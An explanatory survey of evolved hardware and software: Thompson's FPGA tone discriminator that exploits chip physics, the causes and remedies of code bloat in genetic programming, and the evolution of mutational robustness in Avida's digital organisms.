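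The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with external components that charge at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the tones lasts 1,000,000 or 100,000 nanoseconds, so many people thought that the cells alone could not tell the tones apart.

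Each test used five half-second bursts of each tone, in an order that changed every time. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was

(1/10) × |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ is the total reading for the five 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ the total for the five 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ were almost equal. Thompson set them so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave such circuits a slight advantage, and the search became stuck on them. He had also tried recording only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1. That failed, and Thompson stresses that the score must give credit for very small improvements.

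Thompson kept a population of 50 circuits. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220, the best was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. He stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. Most of that time was spent testing the circuits, which took five seconds each.

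To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that fixed the output of randomly chosen cells at a constant value and left each cell fixed if the circuit still performed as well. This resembles a knockout test, except that the changes accumulate. If either of two cells could do a job, the program could fix one of them but not both, so it could detect the function despite the redundancy. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, and Thompson had to check those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without harming the circuit.

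Some of these 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of those in the top left corner constant caused stray pulses or a short delay. Another cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding that cell constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that the cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. He and a colleague later found that all of these cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. In a simulation, changing the delays on those paths had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

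Their later analysis found that the circuit was completely inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, its output reflected how long the input had been high. Neither the simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this. The researchers guessed that some unknown part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

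During evolution, the case of Thompson's chip was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. When he heated it to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. By these measurements, the circuit was less sensitive to temperature than Lehman and colleagues describe. They write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

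Thompson also moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. On a second chip of the same model, the circuit performed worse than on the original.

### Why the search used the chip's physics

Human engineers cannot account for every electrical interaction between the pieces of metal and silicon in a chip, so they divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and build larger units from parts they already understand. In digital design, they treat each logic gate as giving a clean 0 or 1. A real gate is a group of transistors with a continuously varying voltage, so the design must give it time to settle before other parts use its output. A clock usually provides this time. These rules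 make circuits understandable but restrict which ones engineers can design. In *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson and colleagues hypothesize that engineers using conventional methods never consider most possible designs.

Thompson's search changed bits, measured voltages and favored circuits with higher scores, without distinguishing a gate's intended behavior from its side effects. A mutation that improved the output through interference between neighboring cells raised the score just as an improvement in the logic would have.

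*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* argues that circuits tested in the real world can use any constant feature of their environment, even if the experimenter didn't specify it. A simulated creature's only environment is the simulator's code, so Sims's creatures could use an integration error as readily as they used friction.

Evolved circuits are fragile because relying on a condition does not lower their fitness if that condition never changes during testing. Thompson's circuit never had to work on another chip, so selection could not remove any dependence on the first one. Testing did cover a range of temperatures, and the circuit was reliable within that range.

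The circuit was sensitive to a change of chip, but many mutations would have had no effect on it, because 68 of its 100 cells did nothing essential. Thompson notes that populations like his can evolve towards genomes in which fewer mutations do harm, and that using fewer cells is one way to achieve this. He suggests that this may be why the working part of the circuit was so small.

### Making evolved circuits portable

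As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution. He planned to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He hoped that a general solution would then be easier to evolve than a specialized one. He later built a test environment, the Evolvatron, for this purpose.

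The manufacturer soon stopped making his type of FPGA, and other manufacturers kept their configuration file formats secret. According to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, this halted such experiments for nearly two decades. The three researchers resumed the work after other engineers decoded the format of a cheap modern FPGA. They first loaded a hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency varied between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz because of differences between the chips.

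They then evolved an oscillator on a single chip, scoring it by how close its number of pulses in one second came to a target. The best circuit hit the target, but its pulses were irregular, and its frequency later strayed by as much as 100 Hz. One possible cause is that the score counted pulses without checking that they were evenly spaced, and Whitley and colleagues list several others. The circuit gave no output on two of three other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up. It recovered at normal temperature in both cases. The dependence Thompson saw was therefore not peculiar to his 1990s chip.

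*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on the same family of modern chips, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier attempts. This speed would make it more practical to test each circuit under many conditions.

Another approach is to evolve a replacement circuit on the spot when changing conditions make the original fail. *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, a NASA study of electronics for space missions, describes a processor that detects when a circuit is degrading and rearranges the circuit's switches until the desired output returns. However, the processor itself must still work in the same harsh conditions.

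Most engineers avoid the problem by evolving circuits in simulation, which Whitley and colleagues attribute to the need for designs that work on any device. *SPECS* (2026) evolves the wiring and component values of simulated analog circuits, with restrictions that keep every candidate valid. *CircuitsDNA* (2026) evolves multipliers with adjustable accuracy and checks their errors with a SAT solver, a program that can prove statements about logic circuits. It then uses standard industrial software to turn the multipliers into chip designs. Circuits evolved in simulation cannot depend on an unknown quirk of one piece of silicon, so they lack the extra capabilities that Thompson's circuit gained from such quirks. An analog design can still depend on mistakes in its simulator.

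### Robots that spun towards the light

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on physical robots, each with two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* had described a well-known way to make such a robot approach a light, in which the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left. If the light is to the left, the right wheel turns faster and steers the robot towards it. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of each connection between sensors and wheels, to see whether this design would appear.

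Unlike Sims's falling creatures, the robots did what their designers wanted and reached the light, but often not in the way the designers expected. Some drove backwards into it. Others spun in loops, tightening or widening their curve according to the light, so that each loop brought them closer. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning still worked at high motor speeds, at which Braitenberg's design could not correct its course quickly enough. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots and got them stuck in corners less often.

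Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible connection strengths produced spinning, while Braitenberg's design needed a delicate balance between the two wheels. This makes spinning easier to find by chance, and it can also make it more robust. Suppose a single connection strength between 0 and 1 determines the behavior, Braitenberg's design works only from 0.49 to 0.51, and spinning works from 0.58 to 0.98. A random value gives a working spinner 40% of the time and a working Braitenberg robot 2% of the time. If a mutation shifts the value by 0.05, or a slightly stronger or weaker motor has the same effect, every Braitenberg robot stops working, but three quarters of the spinners would keep working whichever way the value shifted. This robustness depends on the working values lying close together. If the same 40% consisted of many narrow, separate ranges, spinning would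 be just as easy to find by chance but much easier to break.

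## Why evolved programs fill with idle code

Thompson's genome always had 1,800 bits, so his circuit could not outgrow its 100 cells. When researchers breed programs that can change length, the programs usually get longer, and they often keep growing well after they stop improving. Much of the research on this growth comes from genetic programming, which starts with a population of random programs, scores each one with a fitness function and breeds from the better ones. A common way to choose a parent is to pick a few programs at random and take the best of them. Offspring are then produced by mutation, which changes a random part of one parent, or crossover, which replaces a random part of one parent with a random part of another.

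The programs are usually trees. Each operation combines the results of the branches below it, and the operation at the top, called the root, gives the program's output. Brackets show the same structure on one line:

```
Parent 1                      (x * x) + (0 * (y + 3))
Parent 2                      (x - y) * 5

(x - y) replaces (y + 3)      (x * x) + (0 * (x - y))
(x - y) replaces (x * x)      (x - y) + (0 * (y + 3))
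```

Parent 1 calculates x², which needs only `x * x`. It multiplies the result of `y + 3` by zero, so crossover in that branch does no harm, while crossover in `x * x` ruins the program. If we count every operation, variable and number, three of the program's nine parts are in the harmless branch. If crossover replaced that branch with a 50-part branch, 50 of the program's 56 parts would be there.

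Nordin and Banzhaf's *Complexity Compression and Evolution* lists other examples of idle code from evolved programs, such as a move left followed by a move right, or a double negation. It calls such code "introns", after the stretches of DNA with that name. John Koza's 1992 book on genetic programming had already mentioned that evolved programs were longer than necessary. Researchers came to use the term "bloat" for growth without a matching gain in fitness, and proposed several explanations for it.

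### Four explanations of bloat

Nordin and Banzhaf argued that idle code protects working code from crossover. Let W be the number of working instructions in a program and L its total length. If P is the program's share of the population, its share in the next generation is roughly

P × (f / F) × (1 − c × d × W/L)

where f is the program's fitness, F is the population's average fitness, c is the probability of crossover, and d is the chance that a crossover in working code does harm. Nordin and Banzhaf call f × (1 − c × d × W/L) the program's effective fitness. A program can raise it by gaining idle code, which increases L, or by doing the same job with fewer working instructions, which reduces W. The table gives invented examples with c × d set to 0.5.

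| | Fitness | Working instructions | Total length | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1.0 | 40 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Program B | 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Program A with more idle code | 1.0 | 40 | 400 | 0.95 |
| Program B with more idle code | 0.9 | 20 | 400 | 0.88 |

At a length of 50, the worse program spreads faster because crossover is less likely to disrupt its working code. With enough idle code, the better program again spreads faster. Nordin and Banzhaf therefore warned that a tight limit on length could stop a search from finding a perfect solution.

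They tested the idea on 2,000 programs that had to reproduce a polynomial, using knockout tests to find idle code. Total length eventually grew exponentially, while the number of working instructions stayed small and fitness kept improving. Crossover was also harmful less often as the proportion of idle code rose. Knockout tests can miss working code that is redundant. Here they could also make the opposite error and count pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as adding one and then subtracting one, as working code.

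William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered a simpler explanation. For any given fitness, there are far more long programs than short ones. Suppose a job needs 20 particular instructions in a fixed order, and the only other instruction is a blank. There is one way to write the program in 20 instructions, 21 ways in 21 instructions, and about 30 million ways in 30. Once improvements become rare, most surviving offspring match their parents' fitness, and a random search will find more of these among the longer programs. *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1998) argues that this growth in length is inherent when the fitness function is fixed and program length can vary.

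Terence Soule proposed one explanation, removal bias, in his doctoral dissertation. Idle code tends to lie low in the program tree, where branches are smaller than average, according to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012). If an idle branch has 10 instructions, crossover can safely remove at most 10 from it, but the branch that replaces them can be any size. Large removals are more likely to cut into working code, and selection discards many of the resulting programs, so the survivors tend to have gained more code than they lost.

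The fourth explanation concerns how crossover spreads out the sizes of programs. Swapping branches doesn't change the average size in a large population, because on average programs gain as much as they lose. It does produce many very small programs and a few huge ones. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, calculated the distribution that crossover produces when it picks branches at random. If every operation takes two inputs, the proportion of programs with n operations approaches

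(1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)^(n+1) × p^n

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n + 1, and p is a constant that is higher when the average program is larger. If p is 0.45, the average program has 54 operations, but the most common program has none at all and consists of a single variable or number. About a fifth have five operations or fewer.

Programs that small can rarely do the task, so selection removes them and the average size rises. Crossover then spreads the sizes out again around the new average. The formula describes crossover without selection. Dignum and Poli note in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits* that it counts operations, and that this count does not convert simply to program length when some operations take more inputs than others.

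### Experiments that separate the explanations

All four explanations depend on selection, and experiments support that part of them. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites Walter Tackett's 1994 finding that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and that bloat did not occur when fitness was ignored. *Fitness Causes Bloat* compared runs with and without selection on a different task, steering a simulated ant along a trail, and also found that selection caused the growth. These results rule out the possibility that programs grow simply because mutation and crossover add more code than they remove. The ant programs varied only by mutation, so bloat does not require the skewed sizes that crossover produces, though these may still add to it.

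Soule tested the protection theory on three very different problems. He concluded that protection definitely caused growth but could not account for all of it, and that removal bias was large enough to explain the rest. That leaves little growth on those problems for Langdon and Poli's explanation to account for. However, their explanation is difficult to separate from removal bias, because both predict that offspring with the same fitness as their parents will tend to be longer.

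Stevenson (2023) tested protection more directly in *The Struggle for Existence*, evolving programs of up to 27 instructions that controlled simulated foragers. In one setting, reproduction carried no penalty, and the most successful early program had two instructions, reproduce and move. Each agent died before it could run any more, so any instructions after these two were idle. Each offspring had a 1 in 30 chance of a single mutation at a random position.

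After 20,000 generations, increasingly long versions of this program had displaced the original, although they executed identical instructions. Any mutation that altered or deleted an instruction hit code the agent needed when the program had two instructions, but only 2 in 27 did when it had 27. Stevenson then repeated the run with the mutation probability applied to each instruction separately, and the longer programs lost their advantage. If they had won only because long programs outnumber short ones, they should still have tended to spread. This is good evidence that the extra instructions spread because they protected the needed ones from mutation, although it comes from one representative run in an unusual setting. In Stevenson's other settings, agents had to spend some of their limited processing steps on extra instructions, and bloat did not evolve.

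### When idle code protects and when it does not

Stevenson's result suggests that whether idle code protects a program depends on how mutations occur. Suppose a program has 20 essential instructions, and any change to one of them is fatal. If every offspring has exactly one random change, the chance of hitting essential code is 50% when the program has 40 instructions in total and 10% when it has 200. If each instruction instead has its own 1% chance of error, as in the earlier example of program A, the essential code remains intact with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, at either length.

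If a second full working copy replaced the 20 idle instructions in the 40-instruction program, and the program could use whichever copy survived, no single change could destroy both. With a 1% error rate per instruction, each copy would fail in about 18% of offspring and both would fail in about 3%, so about 97% of offspring would still work.

| Chance that an offspring still works | One change per offspring | 1% error rate per instruction |
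|---|---|---|
| 20 essential and 20 idle instructions | 50% | 82% |
| 20 essential and 180 idle instructions | 90% | 82% |
| Two working copies of 20 instructions | 100% | 97% |

So true redundancy protects a program under both mutation schemes, but idle code protects it under only one. Standard crossover makes one swap per offspring however long the program is, so it is close to the scheme in the middle column. In Tierra, copying errors depended on the number of instructions copied, so idle code gave no protection against them and took time to copy. The same is true of copying errors in Avida, where researchers later measured robustness directly.

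Redundancy is harder to maintain than the table suggests. With a 1% error rate per instruction, about 67% of offspring inherit both copies intact and 30% inherit only one. Those with one intact copy work normally, but 18% of their offspring will fail. Selection therefore acts against losing a copy only a generation later, and if copying the extra code reduces fitness enough, selection may not preserve the second copy.

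*Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes* (2023) reports many repeated sequences in programs evolved with crossover, but not in programs evolved with mutation alone. The few instructions that affected the output appeared in both repeated and unrepeated code. Crossover therefore seems to create repetition by copying code between programs whether or not that code affects the output, so repeated code is not necessarily a backup.

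### Runs of 100,000 generations

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, looked for both kinds of protection in runs of up to 100,000 generations. Each program had six inputs. Two formed an address that selected one of the other four, and the program had to output the selected value. The 64 possible input combinations served as test cases. The programs were trees of simple logical operations, and Langdon bred them in populations of 500 using crossover without mutation.

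In one typical run, the whole population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. At generation 400, a typical program had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 could affect its output. By generation 4,000, programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 instructions, but almost all shared the same 82 working instructions close to the root.

The idle code lay mostly in branches whose output never changed. Such a branch can arise easily, because an input combined by AND with its opposite always gives 0. Combining that 0 with a second branch by AND also gives 0, whatever the second branch contains. Over the 500 generations after the whole population first scored perfectly, 99.6% of offspring had changes only inside these constant branches, and about 0.4% of those lost their perfect score. Among offspring with changes elsewhere, about 40% lost it.

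Langdon also searched the programs for complete second solutions. For several thousand generations, the average program contained almost exactly one solution, so the robustness in these runs came from idle code rather than backup copies. Crossover should have inserted one whole program into another about 60 times in roughly 1,500 generations, but the double solutions did not spread. A second solution could help if crossover passed it on intact, but crossover hardly ever selected it in a tree of several hundred thousand instructions.

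Langdon's data also show why growth continued after the score could no longer improve. A few offspring still failed in most generations, and 90% of those had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. Selection removed the failures, which were mostly small, so the average size rose slowly. When no offspring failed, size drifted up or down almost at random. The sizes roughly matched the distribution Poli and colleagues had derived for crossover alone, but clustered in ways the formula did not predict. Langdon took this as a sign that even very weak selection mattered.

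This suggests a limit to bloat. In a population of N programs, each with a working core of W instructions and a total length of L, crossover hits a core about N × W/L times per generation. That number falls to one when

L = N × W

Beyond this length, selection has almost nothing to remove and stops driving growth. With 500 programs and an average core of 497 instructions, the limit would be about 250,000 instructions. Langdon tested the idea in ten runs with populations of 50, for which he expected a limit of about 25,000. The programs sometimes reached millions of instructions but always shrank again, and the median of the average sizes was 42,507. The test was loose because only two runs produced a perfect solution and Langdon did not know the size of the working core.

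### Why deep programs absorb errors

Constant branches are an extreme case of information loss, which occurs in most operations. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8, so the result doesn't show which pair was added. An error deep inside a program has to pass through many such operations to reach the output, and any one of them may cancel it.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often altering an intermediate result in an evolved program leaves its output unchanged. He evolved programs to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and let them grow for 1,000 generations. He then took one program from each of ten runs and altered the result at every position in turn, separately for each of the 20 test cases. In one version he added one to the result, and in another he replaced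 it with a random 32-bit number. Of more than 9.7 million random replacements, 99.7% left the output unchanged.

Adding one gave almost the same results, so the size of the error hardly mattered. The number of surviving errors fell about a hundredfold for every 14 to 23 levels of nested operations they passed through, depending on the program. In the smallest program, with 771 instructions and 33 levels, adding one at a random position changed at least one of the 20 outputs 7.5% of the time. In a program with 53,305 instructions and 485 levels, it did so 0.03% of the time. When an error died out at the same operation in every test case, that operation was a multiplication by zero about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, it was a lookup of one of the program's earlier answers, which usually returned a default value because the request was invalid.

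Programs can be robust to mutation without being selected for robustness. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* reports a similar mutation test on image-processing software that people had written in C. More than 53% of the mutated versions compiled and gave identical output. Apart from errors that the software detected, almost no change more than 30 nested functions deep affected the output, even when the changed code ran and altered the data. An evolved program's robustness may therefore be a by-product of its depth, so it does not show that selection favored robustness.

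Programs written as a list of instructions instead of a tree complicate this explanation. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) evolved such programs for 100,000 generations, up to 4 million instructions long, to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The long, successful programs typically withstood both crossover and mutation, yet almost all of their instructions only moved information between storage locations without losing any. The programs still lost information overall as they ran, but loss at nearly every step can't explain their robustness.

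### Costs and remedies

Bloat fills memory and makes programs slower to run. It can also slow adaptation, because idle code that makes a program hard to damage also makes it hard to improve, as *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* points out. Langdon's techniques reduce the running time by recalculating only the parts of a program that a change can affect. By the end of his Fibonacci runs, they executed only 2.9% of the instructions. This shortcut is possible because the programs absorb errors, which may also be why evolution stagnates, according to Langdon (2022), in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*.

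*Evolving Open Complexity* (2021) reports that progress slows dramatically in deep programs and suggests building systems from many shallow ones instead. Its illustration shows 1,300 small trees that average about nine levels in height. But in *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) typically still found hundreds of fitness improvements late in runs of up to 100,000 generations.

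Idle code can be useful. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1995) deliberately added idle code to programs and found that it could improve fitness, performance on new data and computing time. The added code partly replaced the idle code that would otherwise have evolved. This fits the protection theory and means that removing all idle code could hurt a search that relies on crossover.

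The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for each instruction. In Nordin and Banzhaf's formula, effective fitness then becomes

f × (1 − c × d × W/L) − k × L

where k is the penalty per instruction. For a program with a fitness of 1 and 20 working instructions, with c × d again set to 0.5, this is highest when L is √(10/k). A penalty of 0.00001 favors a length of 1,000, and one of 0.001 favors a length of 100. At 0.025, the best length is 20, which leaves no idle code at all.

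A strong penalty can also block useful code. If k is 0.01, five extra instructions must raise the score by at least 0.05 to offset the penalty. When Nordin and Banzhaf applied a moderate penalty to their polynomial problem, it removed all the idle code, but the search failed to find the best solution. They suggested varying the penalty, for example by raising it towards the end of a run. Tight limits on length sometimes sped up the search but often prevented it from reaching the best solution.

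Researchers still choose the penalty largely by trial and error. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a system that evolves formulas to improve predictions from tables of data, tried six penalties between 0.005 and 0.05 and kept the one with the smallest validation error. Other methods are designed to avoid growth. Cartesian genetic programming, described in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), uses fixed-length genomes, although parts of them can still be idle. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, 2026) replaces evolution with a way of building programs based on a theory of human language, and tests it on problems that bloat makes hard for standard genetic programming.

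Shorter programs may also work better on inputs that the fitness function never tested. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) explains that a larger size limit allows more possible programs, which increases the risk of finding one that fits the test data without capturing the underlying rule. Nordin and Banzhaf give an example in which the goal is to square a number and the tests cover only 0, 1, 2 and 3:

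```
if x < 4 then x * x else 0 + 0
```

This program gets a perfect score but returns 0 for every number from 4 upwards. A knockout test would classify `0 + 0` as idle because none of the four tests runs it. With a size penalty, `x * x` alone would score higher, and it gives the right answer for every number.

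## Robust genomes in Avida, 1999 to 2008

Idle code can protect a program in genetic programming, but it does not protect Avida's organisms from copying errors. Their genomes still became more robust when mutation was frequent, though this sometimes made the organisms considerably slower.

### The Avida platform

Avida is the most widely used software platform for studying evolution, according to *avidaR*, a paper on a database of digital organisms. Each organism occupies its own cell on a grid. In the basic set-up it cannot run code in other cells, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. Each organism has a virtual processor with three registers, each holding a 32-bit number, and two stacks for storing more numbers. Its genome is circular, so the processor returns to the first instruction after the last. Jumps find their targets by matching templates, as in Tierra.

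Lenski and colleagues describe the settings they used in 2003. The grid held 3,600 organisms, and every run began with identical copies of a hand-written ancestor. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another during copying, and each new genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring therefore carried an average of

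50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225

mutations. A newborn organism took over its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, at random, and the previous occupant died.

Processor time served as energy. To earn more of it, an organism had to read in 32-bit numbers, perform one of nine logical operations on them and output an answer correct in all 32 bits. Each operation earned a reward only once in an organism's life, and the rewards multiplied together.

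| Operations | Minimum number of NANDs | Reward multiplies speed by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism that performed all nine ran about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

Avida also gave each organism processor time in proportion to its genome length. If L is the length, M is the product of the rewards and S is the number of steps needed to produce an offspring, then fitness is

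L × M / S

The ancestor took 189 steps, so its fitness was 50 × 1 / 189, or about 0.26. When S grows in proportion to L, length cancels out, as it did in Tierra's size-neutral runs.

Ofria, Adami and Collier (2003), in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, examined what happens without this compensation. They took organisms that had evolved in a world with many rewarded tasks, moved them to a world with none, and gave every organism the same processor time. The genomes shrank as the populations lost code that no longer brought rewards. In other runs, the researchers restored the compensation and started from an ancestor with only 20 instructions. Genomes grew most in a world that rewarded 78 tasks, less in one that rewarded 10 and least in one that rewarded none.

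Ofria and his coauthors attribute the growth to organisms storing information about their environment. But length doesn't measure how much of the new code was useful, because the compensation means that idle code carries almost no penalty too.

### Mutating simple and complex organisms

In *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999), Lenski, Ofria, Collier and Adami compared two classes of organism. The simple ones only had to replicate quickly, while the complex ones earned rewards for mathematical operations. The researchers introduced millions of single and multiple mutations into both and measured the effects on fitness. On average, a single mutation harmed the complex organisms less than the simple ones.

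The complex organisms' offspring did not necessarily survive more often, though, because a longer genome also picks up more mutations. For example, if a simple organism has 20 instructions, all vital, and a complex one has 100, of which 60 are vital, a random mutation always kills the simple organism but kills the complex one only 60% of the time. At an error rate of 0.5% per instruction, however, about 90% of the simple organism's offspring escape a fatal error, compared with 74% of the complex organism's.

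The 1999 experiments also showed that epistasis was common. Organisms with several mutations were usually fitter than multiplying the effects of the individual mutations would predict. These interactions were especially important in the complex organisms. One plausible reason is that a task needs many instructions, but an organism can lose the task only once. If a task doubles an organism's speed and either of two mutations destroys the task, each mutation alone halves fitness. The double mutant would keep a quarter of the original fitness if the effects multiplied, but it keeps half.

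According to an influential theory, harmful mutations tend to make one another's effects worse. Lenski had already contradicted it in an experiment with bacteria, and he told O'Neill that the agreement between the results from bacteria and programs suggested something general about how genomes evolve.

### Measuring the information in a genome

Evolution of Biological Complexity, the 2000 paper by Adami and colleagues, measures how much of a genome carries information. Its authors used a version of Avida with 28 instructions and kept every genome at a length of 100. They tried every instruction at every position and counted the number N, including the original, that did no serious harm. The entropy of the position is then

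H = log₂₈ N

If only one instruction works there, H is 0 and the position holds as much information as it can. If all 28 work, H is 1 and the position holds none. The complexity of the genome is its length minus the sum of the entropies:

C = L − (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L)

Here is the calculation for an invented genome of 100 instructions.

| Number of positions | Instructions that work at each | Entropy of each | Total entropy |
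|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.416 | 8.3 |
| 40 | 28 | 1 | 40 |

Its complexity is 100 − 48.3, or 51.7, as if nearly 52 of its instructions were fully fixed and the rest were free to vary. Adding 50 idle instructions would increase both the length and the total entropy by 50, so the complexity would stay the same.

The sum treats positions as independent, so, like a knockout test, it counts redundant instructions as idle. To account for interactions between positions, Adami and colleagues also tested genomes with up to eight mutations at once. Of a billion genomes with eight mutations, only 34 worked at least as well as the original.

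With this correction, a genome from generation 2,991 of one run had a complexity of 49.4, and another from generation 3,194, after a large jump in fitness, had a complexity of 55.0. The size of this gain, about six instructions, depends on the method. It was 6.4 without the correction and 3.0 when the corrected calculation left out mutations that raised fitness.

Adami and colleagues argue that natural selection cannot reduce this kind of complexity in a fixed environment. They compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets fast molecules through in only one direction. The demon sorts molecules that move at random, much as selection determines which random mutations spread.

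The argument assumes a large population that has settled, so every position in the genome varies as much as it can without harming the organism. Selection removes mutations that corrupt useful code, because they lower fitness. A mutation that creates a useful function spreads, and the positions the function depends on can no longer vary freely. Total entropy therefore stays the same or falls, and complexity stays the same or rises. A mutation that destroyed information but raised fitness would break this rule, but Adami and colleagues reply that a population in which that could happen had not yet settled.

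In their experiment, estimated complexity did fall briefly after each new type took over. They attribute this to a flaw in the estimate. Just after a takeover, nearly all organisms are close relatives, so even their idle code looks the same and appears to hold information. The estimate drops back as the idle code accumulates mutations.

The environment has to stay fixed because code stops counting as information once its task no longer earns a reward. Fitness must also depend only on an organism's own genome, which rules out arms races like the one between Tierra's hosts and parasites.

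Even where the argument holds, it does not determine how much information a genome can keep. A task that makes an organism 5% faster might need ten instructions, each with a 1% risk of error. About 90% of offspring would inherit the task intact, so organisms with the task would increase at only about 0.95 times (1.05 × 0.90) the rate of otherwise identical organisms without it, and the population could not keep the task.

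### Survival of the flattest

When mutations are frequent enough, a slow organism whose offspring usually work may outcompete a fast one whose offspring often fail. Claus Wilke and four colleagues, including Lenski and Adami, tested this prediction in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They started two populations from each of 40 different organisms, in identical environments but with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other.

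After 1,000 generations, the researchers compared the most common type in each population. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the type from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster type won at low rates, but in every pair the slower type won once the rate was high enough.

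They called this "survival of the flattest". The phrase comes from picturing fitness as height on a landscape in which neighboring genomes differ by one mutation. The fast types were on tall, steep peaks, where a single mutation could greatly reduce fitness, while the slow types were on lower but flatter ground.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the result with a simple model. Let w be the rate at which a type replicates, U the average number of mutations per genome, and d the share of mutations that are lethal. If all other mutations are neutral, a fraction e^(−Ud) of offspring escape a lethal one, so the type grows at a rate of

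w × e^(−Ud)

The table compares a fast type (w = 1.5, d = 0.9) with a slow type (w = 1.0, d = 0.5).

| Mutations per genome (U) | Growth of fast type | Growth of slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.610 | 0.607 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The two grow equally fast when

U = ln(1.5 / 1.0) / (0.9 − 0.5) ≈ 1.01

and the slow type wins above that rate. The greater the difference in speed, the higher the rate has to be. In this model, a type that replicates ten times as fast as its rival cannot lose until U passes 2.3, even if every mutation kills it and none harms the rival. In two of the 12 pairs, the fast type was more than ten times as fast, yet it still lost at high mutation rates.

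The competitions started with both types already common. In an evolving population, a robust type would have to begin as a single slow mutant among faster rivals. Wilke found in RNA simulations that such a mutant could still take over. According to Wilke and Adami, its chances depend mainly on how well its mutated descendants do and only slightly on its own replication rate.

*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs and confirmed that slow types could win. However, the mutation rate at which this happened depended on an apparently minor setting. Avida gives each organism a random initial fitness so that they do not all try to use the processor at once. The original experiments used the same random values in every competition between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new values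 for each competition, the critical mutation rate rose in eight of the 11 pairs with a clear result. The average rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome, although in one pair the rate fell from about 3.5 to 0.5.

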